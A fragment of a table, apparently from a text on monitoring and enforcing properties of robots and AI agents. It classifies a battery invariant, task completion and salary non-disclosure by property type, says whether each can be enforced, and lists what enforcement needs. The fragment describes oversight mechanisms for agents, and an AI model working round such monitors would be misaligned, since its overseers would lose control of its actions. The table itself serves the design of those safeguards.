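| State invariant: the battery never runs empty away from the charger | Safety | Only with a margin that leaves a way back from every permitted state | A model of the environment, and an action or controller that keeps the robot safe |
| Completion: the cup eventually stands on the table | Liveness; safety if there is a deadline | No | A controller that can still finish the job, and a timer |
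| Non-disclosure: emails reveal nothing about salaries | Not a property of single executions | No, only for a stricter rule | A record of what the agent has read, separate agents, or a second run with invented data |
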